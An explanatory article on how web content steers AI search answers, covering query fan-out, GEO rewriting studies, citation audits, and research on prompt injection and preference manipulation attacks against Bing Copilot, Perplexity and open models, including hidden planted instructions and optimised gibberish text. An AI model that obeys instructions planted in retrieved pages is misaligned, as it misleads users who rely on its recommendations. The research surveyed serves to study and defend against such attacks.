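# Manipulating AI search answers through web content

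## How AI search turns web pages into an answer

An AI search system searches the web and has a language model write an answer from what it finds. The term covers the AI summaries that search engines such as Google show above their results, chatbots that can search the web, such as ChatGPT, and deep-research agents, which run many searches for a single question and write a long report with sources. In a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

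People who write web pages can try to influence these answers. Anyone can publish a page, and the public can also add text, known as user-generated content, to forums, wikis and self-publishing platforms, where pages may already have many readers. A seller, swindler or propagandist who changes the text of these pages may change what the model writes. There are several steps between the page and the answer, and the page author's influence differs at each.

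### From the question to the answer

In Google's AI search, the model first turns a question into several search queries, which run at the same time. Google calls this "query fan-out". Its guide for website owners gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which leads to queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT search uses outside search providers, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries. In Anthropic's web search tool for developers, the model Claude also decides whether to search, and it can search repeatedly before it answers. A page's author does not choose these queries and cannot know their exact wording. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, note that a deep-research agent's queries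 vary from run to run.

Each query goes to a search engine, which returns a ranked list. The model receives this list as data, with a web address, a title, a snippet and sometimes the page's text for each result, according to *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). A snippet is the short summary that a search engine shows under a result's title. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, snippets were about 25 words long. Google's AI features retrieve pages through the company's ordinary ranking systems, and an AI answer can use a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet. The page's author can therefore improve its chances of reaching the model in the same ways that raise its rank in normal search. Because of fan-out, a page that ranks poorly for the user's own question may still rank well for one of the queries that the model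 derived from it. The author also writes the title, and the search engine may take the snippet from a description that the author supplied.

The system then opens some of the pages and shortens them, so some of the text on a retrieved page may never reach the model. Zhang and colleagues compared how three open-source research agents do this. STORM combines the text of all the pages and cuts it off at 4,000 words. Co-STORM, in which several agents hold a conversation about the topic, allows 1,000 words for each turn. OmniThink divides pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and, for each section of its report, keeps the three pieces closest to that section in meaning. Anthropic's newer search tool lets Claude write and run code that filters the results before they enter the context window, the text the model works from.

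Often the system can't retrieve a page's text, so the model's only evidence from that page is the search snippet, a couple of dozen words long. Reddit blocks the simple automated requests that these three agents send, so they normally work from the snippet alone for Reddit threads. Chen and colleagues stored real search results for their experiments and found that about 30% offered only snippet-level content, because of paywalls and limits on automated reading.

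Finally, the model either searches again or writes the answer. By then it may have retrieved many pages. Over 176 test questions, STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 different web addresses per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. The model combines this material into continuous prose and links to some of the sources. At this stage, a page's author can influence the answer only through the text already retrieved, not by changing the model or its instructions. That influence depends on how relevant the text looks, how authoritative it seems and whether other retrieved pages agree with it.

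A user with a list of links sees titles from several publishers side by side. If one result praises a weedkiller and nine do not mention it, or if the praise comes from an anonymous forum comment, the user has a chance to notice. In an AI answer, the model has already made the selection, and the user usually can't see the search queries, the results the model passed over or the passages the system cut. Citations restore some of what a list of links shows, but only if the user follows them. OpenAI advises users on its help page to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, and warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

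Chen and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that users no longer audit the raw results. This is somewhat too strong for summaries above a results page. In a Morning Consult (2025) survey of US adults, 31% said they consult an AI summary as often as they scroll down to the standard results, and 18% said they usually consult the summary and only sometimes scroll further. The assumption fits chatbots and deep-research agents better, because their answer replaces the results page.

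### Retrieved, cited, mentioned, endorsed

Suppose a weedkiller maker publishes a page praising its own product. The system may retrieve the page and pass its text to the model, which researchers call exposure. The answer may cite the page by including a link among its sources. It may mention the claim, which here means naming the weedkiller. It may also endorse the product by presenting it as something to trust or choose.

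One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. A model can read a page and use nothing from it. An answer can cite the weedkiller page for a remark about mowing without mentioning the product, or name the product to warn against it. A claim can also appear in an answer without a link to the page it came from, so a missing citation does not prove that the page had no effect.

Studies differ in which of these outcomes they count, but many call the result the attack success rate, so equal rates can describe different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues mainly measure mention, the share of reports that name an invented product or service. Chen and colleagues measure endorsement. They had a second language model classify each answer as a yes or a no, using instructions on what counts as a recommendation in that field. An answer that named the weedkiller but added that nobody had tested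 it would be a success by the first measure and a failure by the second.

The outcomes are linked by simple arithmetic. If no answer ever mentions the claim without exposure, then

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure).

In a hypothetical example, a thousand people ask about their lawns. The system retrieves the weedkiller page for 600 of them, and 300 of those 600 answers name the product. The probability of exposure is 0.6 and the probability of mention given exposure is 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.3, or 300 answers in a thousand. A much more persuasive page gets its product into 90% of the answers when the system retrieves it, but the system retrieves it for only 5% of the questions. Its probability of a mention is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or 45 answers in a thousand.

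Many experiments fix the first factor, exposure, which affects how their results should be interpreted. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's page had already won a place in the search results, and their software made sure that the first search for each question could return it. Their figures are therefore close to rates of endorsement given exposure. A 30% rate in such a test would fall to 3% in ordinary use if the page surfaced for one question in ten. Zhang and colleagues altered a page's text only when the agent had found that page by itself, so they could measure both factors.

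One answer may rest on many searches, and it is exposed to a page if any of them returns that page. If each of five searches had an independent 10% chance of returning a certain page, the chance that at least one would return it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Related queries tend to return the same pages, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be above 10% unless all five searches returned the same results.

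The condition behind the formula also deserves a look. Zhang and colleagues observed no mention without exposure, which is what one would expect, since they had made up the names. A real weedkiller is different. The model may know it from training or find it on honest pages, and the full expression then has a second term:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure) + Pr(no exposure) × Pr(mention given no exposure).

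If the model names the product in 20% of answers without the maker's page, the earlier example becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. If the answers with and without exposure are otherwise alike, the page has raised the product's rate from 20% to 38%, an increase of 18 percentage points. A test with a real product needs a comparison run without the manipulated page, or it will overstate the page's effect.

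### Instructions, false evidence and training data

A manipulated page can influence the model through an instruction or through its apparent content. In prompt injection, the page contains text written as an instruction to the model, such as an order to recommend a certain weedkiller. The user didn't write the instruction, but it enters the model's context window along with the user's question, and the model may follow it. The usual early reference is a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues on "indirect" prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are placed in external content that a language-model system processes.

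Evidence manipulation puts false or slanted evidence on a page without giving the model any instructions. The page may present a laboratory test that never took place, a review by a customer who does not exist or a slanted expert opinion, and its author counts on the model to treat this like any other evidence. A filter can look for planted instructions by searching for text addressed to the model, because an honest page has little reason to contain any. But an invented test result looks like a real one, so to catch it the system would have to establish whether anyone ran the test. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can reject a planted instruction and still use fabricated evidence in its answer.

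They also compared planted orders with planted facts directly. For each of 44 questions, they added text to one search result in a form that software extracts but a browser does not display, varying only whether the text contained an order or a supposed fact. Across 13 models, the answers recommended the attacker's choice in an average of 0.3% of cases with the order and 2.4% with the supposed fact. Both rates are low, and one model, Gemini 3 Flash, accounts for more than half of the 2.4%. The comparison shows that resistance to planted orders does not carry over fully to planted facts, but it gives little information about false evidence displayed openly on a page.

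Poisoning a model's training data is a different kind of attack from either. The attacker plants text in material that a developer will later use to train a model, and any effect it has comes from changing the model itself. The text can then influence answers even when the system runs no search, and no citation leads back to it. Retrieval doesn't change the model, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a way to give a model outside knowledge without retraining. New text on a page can therefore affect answers as soon as the search engine picks it up, and stops affecting them once it is gone from both the page and the search engine's stored copy.

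The open web also differs from the private document collections that many companies connect to their models. Researchers have shown that adding a few false texts to such a collection can produce the answers an attacker wants, but Zhang and colleagues object that this work assumes the attacker has access to the collection. On the open web, an attacker can easily publish a page, but nothing guarantees that a search engine will return it.

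### Optimization and spam

Website owners were trying to get their pages into search results long before AI search. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of making pages rank higher in those results, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the industry is worth more than $80 billion a year. Search spam is the illegitimate form of SEO, which uses techniques that deceive users or manipulate a search engine into featuring content prominently. Search Engine Land reported that Google had expanded the definition in its spam policies, which previously covered only ranking, to include attempts to manipulate AI responses. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and reports that it added no new rules. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI search systems cite or repeat it. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, who tested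 which features of a page raise its visibility in AI answers. Google's guide treats GEO as largely ordinary SEO.

GEO can be honest or deceptive, and the boundary is hard to draw because many of the rules depend on why someone published the content. Google encourages website owners to write what their visitors want to know, but forbids them to create separate pages for every variation of a question if they do so primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses. A page about preventing weeds could be allowed or forbidden, depending on why its owner wrote it. Similarly, a publisher may host third-party articles, but Google objects if an article is there mainly because the publisher's site already ranks well.

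The techniques are also neutral. Statistics, quotations and references can make a page more useful to readers and make an AI system more likely to draw on it. A gardener who adds the results of a real trial and a seller who invents the results make the same change to the page. A search engine can look for signs of abuse, such as hidden text or hundreds of near-identical pages, but the text that reaches the model doesn't show the seller's purpose or whether the figures are true.

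## Which features of a page make models cite it

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named generative engine optimization in *GEO* and tested it. They rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured how much of an AI answer each page then filled. Later studies have used other measures, and their results are less encouraging for website owners.

### The first tests

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions from nine sources, including real searches on Bing and Google, essay questions from an Oxford college and questions written by GPT-4. For each question, they stored the text of the top five Google results. They ran their tests on 1,000 of the questions. For each one, they picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and then gave GPT-3.5 all five pages to write an answer with citations. They tried nine kinds of rewrite. Four added material: statistics, quotations,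 references to sources, or keywords from the question. The other five changed the style, making the text more fluent, simpler, more technical, more authoritative or richer in unusual words.

In a list of links, a page's rank is a fair measure of its visibility. An AI answer is continuous text, so the researchers counted the words in the sentences that cite the page. They gave more weight to sentences near the start, which users are more likely to read:

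visibility = Σ [words(s) × e^(−p(s)/N)] ÷ total words in the answer.

The sum runs over the sentences s that cite the page, p(s) is a sentence's position in the answer, and N sets how quickly the weight falls. Pages cited in the same sentence share its words equally. The researchers then scaled the scores of all the cited pages to add up to 100%.

In an answer with four 20-word sentences, each citing a different page, N is 4. The page cited first scores 20 × e^(−1/4) ÷ 80, or about 0.195, and the page cited last scores 20 × e^(−4/4) ÷ 80, or about 0.092. After scaling the scores to total 100%, the first page has 35% of the visibility and the last has 17%, although each page's sentence makes up a quarter of the answer.

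Unaltered pages scored 19.3% on average, close to the 20% that an even split among five pages would give. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the often repeated claim that GEO can raise visibility by about 40%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7%, and adding references to 24.6%. An authoritative tone helped little, and adding keywords, an old SEO technique, lowered the score to 17.7%.

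The measure does not depend on whether the added material is true. In one example from the paper, the rewriting model added a claim that "robotic involvement" had risen 70% over the last decade, a figure that was not in the original article.

In a separate run that gave all five pages the same treatment, adding references raised the visibility of pages that Google had ranked fifth by 115.1% on average and lowered that of top-ranked pages by 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as a chance for small publishers to compete with large ones. However, the scores in each answer always add up to 100%, so pages can gain visibility only at the expense of others. The 115.1% gain also looks large because low-ranked pages tend to start with little visibility. A page that goes from 4% of an answer to 8.6% has gained 115%.

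The researchers repeated the test with 200 questions on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. Quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%, a relative gain about half as large as in the main test. References raised the word-based score from 24.1% to 26.8% but lowered a second score, based on GPT-3.5's ratings of qualities such as a citation's relevance and influence, from 24.7 to 19.0.

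The researchers uploaded these pages to Perplexity as files, so it did not have to find them. Most GEO research similarly fixes the set of retrieved pages, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). A rewrite that helps once the model has been given the page could still leave the page's search ranking unchanged or lower it.

### Which page the model believes

A page can supply much of an answer's text without determining its conclusion. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how web text affects the conclusion in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they took the passage most relevant to the question. They then gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer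 using only these.

The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and calculated its win rate, the share of trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2. The LLaMA-2 tests covered 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

In every model except GPT-4, the strongest predictor of a win was how closely the passage matched the question in meaning. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers then edited the passages and compared the effect of each edit with that of adding meaningless text. Edits that tied a passage more closely to the question raised its win rate, even when they left the content almost unchanged. Scientific references, extra information and a more objective tone had no effect or lowered the win rate, although people use such cues to judge websites.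 When the researchers asked the models to rate how convincing a single passage was, the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

These results partly conflict with the 2023 tests, in which adding references raised a page's visibility and adding keywords lowered it. Here, references did not help a passage win, while keywords raised the win rate. References may have helped only in the earlier tests because they give the model more to write about but have no bearing on whether the answer is yes or no.

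The experiment was also more restrictive than real search. The models saw no web address, date or layout, so they could not favor a publisher with a good reputation. They had to choose a side, whereas an ordinary answer could describe the disagreement. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### A retest with a different measure

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) retested eight of the nine rewrites from 2023 on about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. They added two of their own, one combining several earlier rewrites and one placing a summary written for language models at the top of the page. Three of the six subject areas involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and three involved answering questions (from general web searches, news and debates). GPT-4o mini did the rewriting, and GPT-4o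 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers. The tests covered only honest improvements, not attacks designed to promote a chosen product.

The study measured the order in which an answer cited its pages, so a page cited fourth before a rewrite and second after it had gained two places. Most rewriting produced almost no gain. Only three of 54 combinations of rewrite and subject area gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three gains were in product recommendation and came from the two new rewrites, and the largest was 0.36 places.

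The average changes were small, but some pages moved a lot. When the researchers added the summary to retail pages, 61% of the pages kept their place, 26% rose and 13% fell. Adding statistics lowered pages in some areas, by an average of 0.53 places in web questions and 0.80 in debates.

| Change to the page | Visibility, Aggarwal and colleagues (unaltered: 19.3%) | Places gained on web questions, Puerto and colleagues | Places gained in retail, Puerto and colleagues |
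|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 27.2% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Statistics | 25.2% | −0.53 | −0.07 |
| Better fluency | 24.7% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| References | 24.6% | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| No rewrite, but first in the model's input | not tested | 0.87 | 2.77 |

Much of the disagreement with the 2023 results comes from how the studies measure a gain. Suppose an answer has five sentences of equal length, and one of them cites a weedkiller maker's page, which is the third source cited. The maker adds a quotation to the page, and the answer now has six sentences of that length, two of them about the page. The page's share of the words has risen from 20% to 33%, but it is still cited third. Aggarwal and colleagues would count a large gain because they measure share of words, while Puerto and colleagues would count none because they measure citation order.

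Puerto and colleagues give this explanation themselves, but they also argue that the 2023 gains generally shrink once the score takes position into account. The 2023 figures don't support that argument. Pages with added quotations score 27.8% without the adjustment for position and 27.2% with it, while unaltered pages score 19.5% and 19.3%, so the relative gain is almost the same. But the adjusted score still depends heavily on the number of words, so it can't show that the citations moved earlier in the answer. The studies also used different models and questions, which may explain some of the gap.

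A later experiment separates whether a page is cited at all from how often it is cited. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), Selvam and Ghosh had an agent running GPT-5.4 search the web for 130 everyday questions, and saved everything it retrieved. They found 113 pairs of pages in which both pages supported the same fact, so the model could properly cite either. For one page in each pair, they prepared two versions with the same facts, one in plain paragraphs and the other with headings, lists or tables. They put each version into the saved search results and had the model write its answer again.

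The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer than the plain one, which averaged 2.7. But the chance that the answer cited the page at all rose by only 4.5 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. This resembles the split between the earlier studies, since presentation affected how much the model used a page more clearly than whether it used the page at all. The wording of the two versions also differed somewhat, so layout may not explain the whole effect.

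Chance also had a large effect. When Selvam and Ghosh had the model answer again from identical material, whether it cited a given page changed in 15% of cases. A website owner who edits a page and checks only one answer could easily mistake a chance citation for a result of the edit.

### Position and competition

In C-SEO Bench, a page's position in the model's input mattered far more than any rewrite. Moving an unaltered page to the front of the list raised its citation rank by an average of 2.77 places in retail, 0.87 in web questions and 0.70 in news. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary SEO, which determines that order, remains essential. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of SEO, because the experiment assigned pages first place, the best result SEO could achieve.

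Selvam and Ghosh found a much weaker effect of position on whether the model cites a page at all. In their saved searches, the model cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. Most of that gap may exist because the search engine tends to put better pages first. When the researchers swapped the two pages in a pair and changed nothing else, the higher position raised the citation rate by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a separate check it made no difference. The two studies are compatible, because a model that works through its sources in order will cite the first one early even if it would also have cited that page from further down.

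Rewriting also becomes less useful as more authors do it. Puerto and colleagues applied their two best rewrites to between one and ten of the competing pages. The average gain fell steadily as more pages were rewritten, approaching zero when every page was rewritten the same way. This follows largely from the measure, since one page can move up only if another moves down. The 2023 run with all five pages rewritten had a similar result when measured in words, with the lower-ranked pages gaining words and the top one losing them.

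Rewriting may work better when software adapts it to a particular AI search system. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes a method that works out a system's preferences and rewrites pages to match them. The method beat earlier GEO methods on three datasets. In *E-GEO* (2025), a study of online shopping, automatically tuning the rewriting instructions worked much better than 15 handmade strategies. A short instruction telling the model to flag questionable content put openly manipulative pages at a disadvantage, and the tuning then tended to produce honest prose. These results suggest that C-SEO Bench's findings reflect the weakness of generic advice, such as adding statistics to every page, more than a limit on rewriting itself.

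### Text written by models

Language models now write many web pages themselves, and several studies have found that other models favor this text.

The preference may start in retrieval. Neural retrievers represent questions and passages as lists of numbers and return the passages that best match the question. Since 2024, researchers have reported that these retrievers often rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency they call source bias. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections containing both kinds of text. They scored the top five results from −1 (all model-written) to +1 (all human-written), giving higher-ranked results more weight. For example, if model-written passages took the first two places and human-written ones the next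 three, the score would be about −0.11.

The five retrievers trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages consistently favored model-written text. On a collection based on real Bing searches, their scores ranged from −0.02 to −0.12, where negative scores indicate a preference for model-written text. The other eight had mixed preferences, and some clearly favored human text. When the researchers trained three of those eight on relevance examples, all three shifted toward model-written text, and one retriever's score fell from +0.28 to +0.01.

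Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' bias toward model-written text to the training examples. The passages that people had marked as relevant tended to be more predictable, word by word, than the rest of the collection. Model-written text is also more predictable, so a retriever that learns to reward predictability will favor it too. Predictability correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, so it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers reduced the bias either by choosing the training examples differently or by correcting the finished retriever.

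Older search methods that match keywords show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). These experiments do not show whether Google and Bing, which combine many signals to rank pages, have the same bias.

Language models may also favor model-written text when they choose between options. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between items with human-written and model-written descriptions. For both products and research papers, the models mostly chose the items described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers also asked people to choose, to check whether the model-written descriptions were simply better. A later published exchange about the study discussed its human judges and datasets. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data and detected no extra preference for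 a model's own writing, which suggests that the models share a general taste for model-written text.

Choosing between two descriptions is much simpler than answering from a dozen web pages. Neither the retrieval tests nor this one measured how often a commercial AI search system would cite a page because a model had written it.

### What deployed systems cite

In 2026 several research groups recorded the sources that commercial systems display. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between 13 March and 21 April. Google showed an AI Overview, its summary above the results, for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

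The 7,583 overviews contained 61,212 references to 7,479 sites. YouTube received the largest share of references (5.5%), followed by Wikipedia (4.4%). More than half of the sites appeared only once in the 40 days. Nearly 30% of the cited sites were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Xu and colleagues infer that Google selects sources for its overviews separately from ranking its ordinary results. Query fan-out could also explain why some of these sites were missing.

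Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of sources, using a scale from 0 to 1 based on expert and public ratings of news sites. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all results on the first page. But the first result alone averaged 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.74 for overviews of the same searches. The ratings covered only about 60% of the overviews' references and half of the ordinary results.

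The overviews relied much less on user-generated content than ordinary search did. Social media, video and forum sites supplied 14.2% of their references, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of search results. Reddit accounted for less than 1% of the overviews' references. These figures exclude Wikipedia, which the public can also edit. Including it would raise the overviews' share to about 19%. All the data come from trending searches in the United States, half of them about sports, and the mix may differ for other searches, such as those about products.

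Xu and colleagues used a language model to check 98,020 claims in overviews and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. However, their software could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%.

The sources that AI search cites differ greatly between companies. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, put 500 questions to Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu in June and July 2026. The most-cited site received 27.1% of all references in Baidu's Chinese answers, compared with 6.6% in Google's Chinese answers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all sites receive the same number of references and close to 1 when a few receive nearly all, was 0.895 for Baidu and 0.500 for Google.

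Baidu's most cited sites included its own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service, all of which accept user contributions. Of the 3,183 sites that either company cited in Chinese, both cited only 103, although their answers were usually similar in meaning. Li and colleagues searched from Milan with machine-translated questions, so users in China may see different results.

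An audit of 11,500 searches, summarized in *User First Intelligence* (2026), also found little overlap between the sources used by Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini. The paper describes experiments in which AI search systems favored independent sites over a brand's own pages more strongly than Google's ordinary search did. If that holds generally, a weedkiller maker would gain more from praise on someone else's site than from improving its own.

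In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written text among the pages that chatbots cite. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and were able to read 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages they collected. Detection software classified about 16% of the pages they read as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Almost all of the pages classified as AI-written were on sites outside the 25 most cited.

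The true share may be higher. The detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Even an exact figure would not show that the systems prefer AI-written text, because the study did not examine the pages they retrieved but did not cite. If 16% of all the retrieved pages were AI-written, citing pages at random would produce the same share on average.

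All these audits cover only the sources that a system displays, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating those as a complete record of what the system retrieved. Audits also have nothing to examine when an answer cites no sources, as was the case for 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions. This happened more often when the question was long, complex or risky.

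## Pages written to make a model recommend a product

The first GEO tests measured how much of an AI answer a page could fill. In 2024, three research groups treated the same influence as a security problem and asked whether a seller could make a model recommend a product it would not otherwise have recommended. In their threat models, which describe what an attacker wants, knows and can change, the attacker wants the model to recommend a particular product and can change the text of web pages, but cannot control the user's question, the search engine or the model.

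### A simulated shop

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) simulated a shop with ten invented coffee machines. Meta's model Llama-2 received a user's request for an affordable machine along with all ten product descriptions, including prices and customer ratings. The seller could only add text to the description of its own machine. An algorithm composed this text over 2,000 rounds, searching for characters that made the model more likely to name the product first. The resulting text looked like gibberish to a human reader.

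The model almost never suggested a $199 machine to a user who wanted something affordable. The algorithm needed only 100 rounds to find text that made this machine the first recommendation despite that request. An $89 machine that usually came second also tended to move up to first. The researchers ran the model 200 times with and without the added text to confirm each result.

These gains depended on the order of the products in the model's input. When the researchers shuffled the list, the same text moved the $199 machine up in about 40% of runs and made no difference in about 60%. For the $89 machine, it hurt about as often as it helped. Text prepared for varying product orders worked much better, but the seller still needed access to a model's internal workings. Llama-2's developer publishes these, while the companies behind most commercial AI search systems do not. Kumar and Lakkaraju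 cite other research in which text made this way also worked on closed models such as GPT-4, but they did not test this themselves.

### Real products and a commercial model

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used manufacturers' own web pages instead of the invented shop. It covered 50 product categories, such as tablets, with eight brands in each. A model received all eight pages for a category in random order and wrote a recommendation. The product it mentioned first scored 8, the next 7 and so on, and any product it left out scored 0.

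Before testing any attacks, the researchers measured what determined the ranking. They swapped product names between pages, so that one brand's name appeared in another brand's text, and checked whether the ranking followed the name or the text. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 relied heavily on the names, and the page text had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo. A page's position in the input also influenced all the models, which tended to favor earlier pages. Puerto and colleagues later found a similar effect in C-SEO Bench.

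In each category, the researchers then planted an instruction to the model on the page of the product with the lowest average score. A second language model wrote the instruction and revised it based on the scores it achieved.

| Model | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
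| Sonar Large Online (Perplexity) | 2.89 | 54.2% |

The last column shows a product's gain as a share of the points it could have gained. A product that rises from a score of 2 to 7 has gained five of the six points available, or 83%. Ordinary page text had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, but the model followed planted instructions more readily than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to any text that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears.

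Sonar Large Online was a Perplexity model that could read the web. The researchers put altered pages containing instructions written for GPT-4 Turbo on their own server and gave Sonar the links. The promoted products still gained almost three places on average, so an attacker could prepare text on one company's model and use it against another's. The paper's abstract describes this as an effective transfer to the search service perplexity.ai, which is more than the measurements support, because Sonar read live pages but did not have to find them, and the evidence from the full service was anecdotal.

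### Live tests on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested two public AI search systems, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They define a "preference manipulation attack" as web text that leads a model to favor the attacker's product over its competitors, whether or not the text contains an instruction. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own website. Some pages contained text hidden from human visitors, mostly instructions to the model. An ordinary search would not have returned such new pages, so the researchers named their website in their questions.

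In one test, Bing compared the invented cameras with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of answers without planted text. With planted text, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras.

In another test, Bing could recommend either or both of two similar invented cameras. Without planted text, it always recommended both. With planted text on one camera's page, it was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Since Bing had already recommended that camera every time, the attack worked entirely by reducing recommendations of the other camera. According to Nestaas and colleagues, ordinary SEO offers no comparable way to push a competitor down.

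A page can also affect how a search engine treats a different site. In a longer version of the paper, published in June 2024, Nestaas and colleagues planted text on one news page to make Bing cite only an invented newspaper. This succeeded in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% for planting text on a product's own page. But in 80% of the successful trials, Bing did not mention the page with the planted text. A seller who benefited from such a page could plausibly deny any connection with it.

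Users rarely name a website in their question, so the researchers added a test that didn't name one. Their group's main website and its page on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, both ranked in the top five results for the group's web address. They added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the group, and then asked for information about the group. They ran ten trials each with Perplexity's default model, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, all through Perplexity. The models read the GitHub page in 23 of the 30 trials (77%) and repeated its claim in all 23. Bing Copilot gave a similar answer in all five of its trials. The 77% rate came from a question with few competing pages, and a search for the best camera would have many more.

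The researchers reported their findings to the companies in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and added protections, so the Bing figures describe the system before those protections.

### Why every seller has a reason to attack

If planted text works for one seller, its competitors have a reason to use it too. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four invented products and varied how many of the four pages contained an attack. A seller without planted text could get more recommendations by adding some, no matter how many competitors had already done so. Yet when all four pages contained attacks, the systems recommended each product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

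This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this mathematically with two sellers of equivalent products. The market is worth 1, and the sellers share it equally if neither attacks. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers share a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because the answers are worse and users trust them less.

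The payoffs to a seller are then:

- neither attacks: 1/2
- the seller attacks alone: p + (1 − p)/2 − c
- only the competitor attacks: (1 − p)/2
- both attack: βp²/2 + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 − c

Suppose two weedkiller makers, A and B, can each launch an attack that costs 0.05 and succeeds 80% of the time, and that two successful attacks halve the value of the market. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first.

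| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.85 |
| **A attacks** | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.29 |

If B doesn't attack, A can raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.85 by attacking. If B attacks, A can raise its payoff from 0.10 to 0.29 by attacking too. The same is true for B, so both have a reason to attack. But if both do, each gets 0.29 instead of the 0.50 it would get if neither did.

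Together the two makers have lost 0.42, of which 0.10 is the cost of the attacks. The other 0.32 is damage to the market, which loses half its value when both attacks succeed, as they do 64% of the time. If attacks cost nothing and did not make the answers less useful, each maker would still receive 0.50 after they attacked each other. The makers' loss in this model therefore depends on users or AI systems reacting to the manipulation, as Claude 3 Opus did when it refused to choose. Users may be worse off even without such a reaction, because the recommendation no longer depends on which weedkiller is better.

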